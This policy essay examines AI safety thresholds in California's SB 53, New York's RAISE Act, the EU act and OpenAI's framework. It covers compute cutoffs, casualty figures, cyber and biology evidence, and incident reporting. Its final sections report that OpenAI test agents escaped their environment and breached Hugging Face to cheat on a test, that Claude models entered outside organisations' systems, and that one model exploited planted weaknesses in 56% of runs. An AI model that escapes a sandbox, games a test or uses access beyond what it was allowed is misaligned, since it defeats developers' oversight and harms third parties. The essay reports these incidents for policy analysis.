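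A fixed threshold goes out of date as chips get cheaper, because a growing number of ordinary models cross it. It also goes out of date as training methods improve, because dangerous models can then fall below it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) names more efficient algorithms and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, as causes of this second problem. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2026, which is below California's threshold. By 2028 it would need about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold too.

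Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the public could get a "false sense of security". DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a thirtieth of the computing in California's threshold, yet it performed close to the leading American models on many tests when it came out. LawAI defends computing power as an initial filter that regulators can supplement with tests of what a model can do. This is a good argument for an easy first check, but SB 53 has no second check that brings in a model below the threshold.

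SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. Its fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure legislators raised from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on developer features such as number of employees, because these can miss important companies. A new laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue could train the most powerful model and still not have to publish a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are covered.

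The EU can correct its computing threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can amend it without a new act, and Annex XIII of the act lists other criteria for designating a model, including test results and the number of users. A scientific panel can also alert regulators to models that the threshold misses. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust who was covered. Legislators replaced this power with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology, due from January 2027, which the legislature need not follow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The law directs the department to favour definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Both criteria favour computing power over tests of ability, so the department may well recommend another computing threshold.

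(The committee's analysis also describes SB 1047's 10²⁶ as operations per second, which would make it a speed instead of a total. A machine that fast would be 2.5 million times faster than the data centre above.)

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

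Summaries of the law soon left out serious injuries. The committee's own synopsis and Brookings both refer to "more than 50 deaths". An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would also count under the text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Legislators published no derivation for either number. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed an earlier version of the bill, in which the figure was more than 100 people. Its September analysis explains that the law covers weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control because such harms used to require expertise that a search engine could not supply. It doesn't explain the figure of 50. It lists many amendments that narrowed the bill, but omits the halving of the casualty figure, which broadened it.

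If the definition's two thresholds, harm to 50 people and $1 billion of damage, are equally bad, each person counts for $20 million. The earlier version implied $10 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so an analyst could have defended either version as a round number. But the definition also counts serious injuries, which agencies value at less, and nothing in the committee's discussion suggests that anyone made this comparison.

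For some scenarios, the exact threshold hardly matters. An engineered pandemic would cause more than 10,000 casualties, so a developer whose model might help cause one is covered whether the threshold is 50, 100 or 10,000. The threshold does matter for cyberattacks, which could easily do $300 million of damage without hurting anyone.

New York took its figure from California's law. The RAISE Act, New York's law, still used 100 deaths in December 2025, when Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* compared the two. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the compromise replaced much of the bill with California's language. The final version, quoted in *New York Finalizes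 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, uses California's "more than fifty people" and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The other changes support this explanation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A fresh assessment of the danger would be unlikely to make the law stricter by lowering the number of casualties while also weakening it by lowering the penalties, but copying another state's law could explain both changes. Two states now use the figure of 50, and a third could cite both, although neither has published a reason for it.

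OpenAI uses much larger numbers. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and releases models, defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework doesn't derive these figures either.

| Document | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
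| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | 100 or more | $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions |

OpenAI's dollar figure is at least 200 times California's. The gap is partly reasonable because the two figures are used for different decisions. California's determines what a company must assess and disclose, which is a fairly small burden, while OpenAI's helps the company decide which abilities might justify delaying a product. The words "catastrophic" and "severe" alone do not show how far apart the two standards are.

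### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

SB 53 leaves each large developer to define which abilities make a model dangerous. The developer must write its thresholds into a published framework, comply with it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A definition that a company first wrote for its own use can therefore have legal consequences.

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if, given a general goal, it can invent a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

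On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Because of this doubt alone, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the test environments and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions. Anthropic had applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for the same reason, and a British government report later treated those safeguards as proof that the model was dangerous.

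If a rule requires safeguards unless a company can show that its model is safe, the company can't avoid them by skipping tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of models that have the ability and 20% of those that don't. The chance rises to 53% if the model is flagged and falls to 3% if it isn't. A company that accepts a risk of up to 10% would add safeguards only if the model was flagged. Now suppose the test has become so easy that every new model is flagged. The result then gives no information about the model, so the chance stays at 20% and the company must add safeguards. As more tests stop distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones, more models will require safeguards under the rule.

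The rule's weakness is that it doesn't attach a probability to "cannot rule out". One company might use the phrase for a 5% chance and another for 40%, and outsiders could not tell the difference. A company under commercial pressure could also decide it had ruled out a danger that a more cautious company would still take seriously.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed it did. In those 25 days the company had gathered more evidence:

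- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
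- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The unreported flaws are the best evidence, since a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem nobody had published. But the published examples do not quite match the definition. Three systems (a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine) are few to count as "many", and the phrase "expert-led" doesn't specify how much the experts helped. OpenAI also paraphrased its own standard in the announcement, describing a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to achieve than working "without human intervention". OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and it promised further details in a later document.

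OpenAI put stricter controls on Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical, so the designation itself changed less. Those controls were already running by September, and the main new measure limited customers' access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI would have lost a few weeks if the extra tests had cleared Astra, but waiting for proof would have meant that its staff spent those weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls.

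News coverage kept the distinction better than it did with the pandemic and invasion figures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted "cannot rule out" in its first sentence. OpenAI helped by putting the doubt in its main claim instead of a footnote, so journalists could not report the news without it.

### The evidence on biological weapons

Doubt has lasted longer in biology because nobody can safely run the decisive test. OpenAI set out stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level. Such measures address a scenario in which an attacker uses AI to make a pathogen that spreads before anyone can stop it. *AI titans' biggest private fear* (2026) found that almost all the AI experts Axios asked named this danger first and called it plausible but not likely.

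The same article cites a survey of 272 researchers, who gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and "another 12%" for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Adding these to get 24% would double-count some risks, such as a pathogen made with AI, which would belong in both categories. Neither figure is an estimate for a pathogen alone.

California's legislators relied on weaker evidence. The committee described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with methods for making them and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. No second group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. It also didn't test whether students could follow the instructions in a laboratory, which can be much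 harder than finding them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

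These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If AI had truly doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, AI would have had to raise the rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without it. The result is compatible with AI somewhat lowering novices' success rate or nearly doubling it. In four of the five individual tasks, the AI group did slightly better.

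The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. It is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence of what trained biologists could do with them, and almost no evidence of what either group could do with the models of late 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their safeguards before the trial's results existed, so the trial can't show that they were wrong to be cautious, but it does give them a reason to review those safeguards. If a larger trial with current models also found no benefit, a company could relax some restrictions that now block legitimate biologists. Without new trials, safeguards adopted because of uncertainty could remain for years simply because nobody had reduced it.

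### Company target dates

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at this goal. OpenAI repeated the target in September 2026, when it said it had reached an earlier goal of building a system that could do the work of a research intern on well-defined tasks lasting a few days.

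The 2028 date is a target, not a forecast or a planning figure for anyone else. OpenAI can hire researchers and buy chips to meet its target, whereas a health service can't change how many people catch flu by announcing a number of beds. OpenAI also decides what counts as success. By its own measurements it met the first goal on time, and outsiders would need an agreed test before they could judge the second. A government preparing for an automated researcher in March 2028 should ask OpenAI's staff how likely they think it is, because the target doesn't include a probability.

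Anthropic's marker for AI that transforms AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It has no date, but it requires a baseline pace for comparison. On METR's figures, time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. By that measure, progress is now 2.2 times as fast as its long-run average, though faster chips and larger budgets could explain the change even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research. The pace has not doubled if the baseline starts in 2024. A company would also need months of data to confirm that a doubling was sustained, and AI would be advancing at the faster rate during those months.

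Investors read these statements too. An AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), says both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while warning that AI might soon design its own successors. Critics called the warnings "fear-mongering" or a calculated appeal to investors. Like Admiral Davidson, a company that needs money has a reason to stress urgency, so the dates it predicts need outside evidence.

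### Rehearsing a catastrophe

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing how the public and politicians would react to an AI disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include attacks that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. OpenAI told Axios that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for various circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

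According to the same report, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months, or between about April and October 2027. The forecast gives no probability and does not define a major event. It had already come true if a breach of one company's computers counts, but not if the event has to meet California's definition of a catastrophe. The exercises don't confirm the forecast, just as RAND's games didn't show that mass job losses were likely.

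The exercises could still affect policy. Much of the planning concerns how to educate members of Congress. The executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Legislators in a hurry would probably use existing thresholds, including California's 50 people and 10²⁶ operations, and would have little time to check where the numbers came from.

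### The breaches of 2026

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI executives direct attention to imagined catastrophes, and that their claims draw more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. By contrast, the advocacy group says, companies respond to present harms by asking for more research. It is fair to call the figure of 50 casualties speculative, but the word no longer fits the claim that AI systems can escape a test and attack somebody else's computers.

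In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards because it believed the test environment was sealed off. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the agents found a way onto the internet without human direction, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said they were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

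The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

In the breaches, agents from two leading developers did during ordinary testing what had until recently appeared mainly in scenarios. This doesn't show that such agents will kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. A company with weaker defences might have suffered more, or might have had less worth reaching. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but the company had deliberately weakened those safeguards for the test from which the agents attacked.

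OpenAI then built a test from the incident, placing tempting security weaknesses around a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to exploit them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs. If it made no attempts in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 36 attempts with 1,200 agents working at once.

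The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply and that Wiener considers this a mistake. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A breach that harms only property counts as a realised catastrophe only if it causes more than $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its own developer can also be reportable, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The gap arose from a late amendment, included in the committee's list, that limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

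A figure that defines a catastrophe is a poor threshold for deciding which incidents must be reported. If one breach in 100 grows into a disaster, a regulator that hears only about disasters will miss an average of 99 smaller breaches before its first report. AlgorithmWatch's complaint has some merit, because a law written for extreme events did not cover one that actually happened.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", though the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047. The proposed trigger doesn't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount. The Department of Technology's yearly review won't necessarily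 lead to such a change, because its legal mandate is only to reconsider which models and developers are covered. The definitions of a catastrophe and of a reportable incident have no scheduled review.
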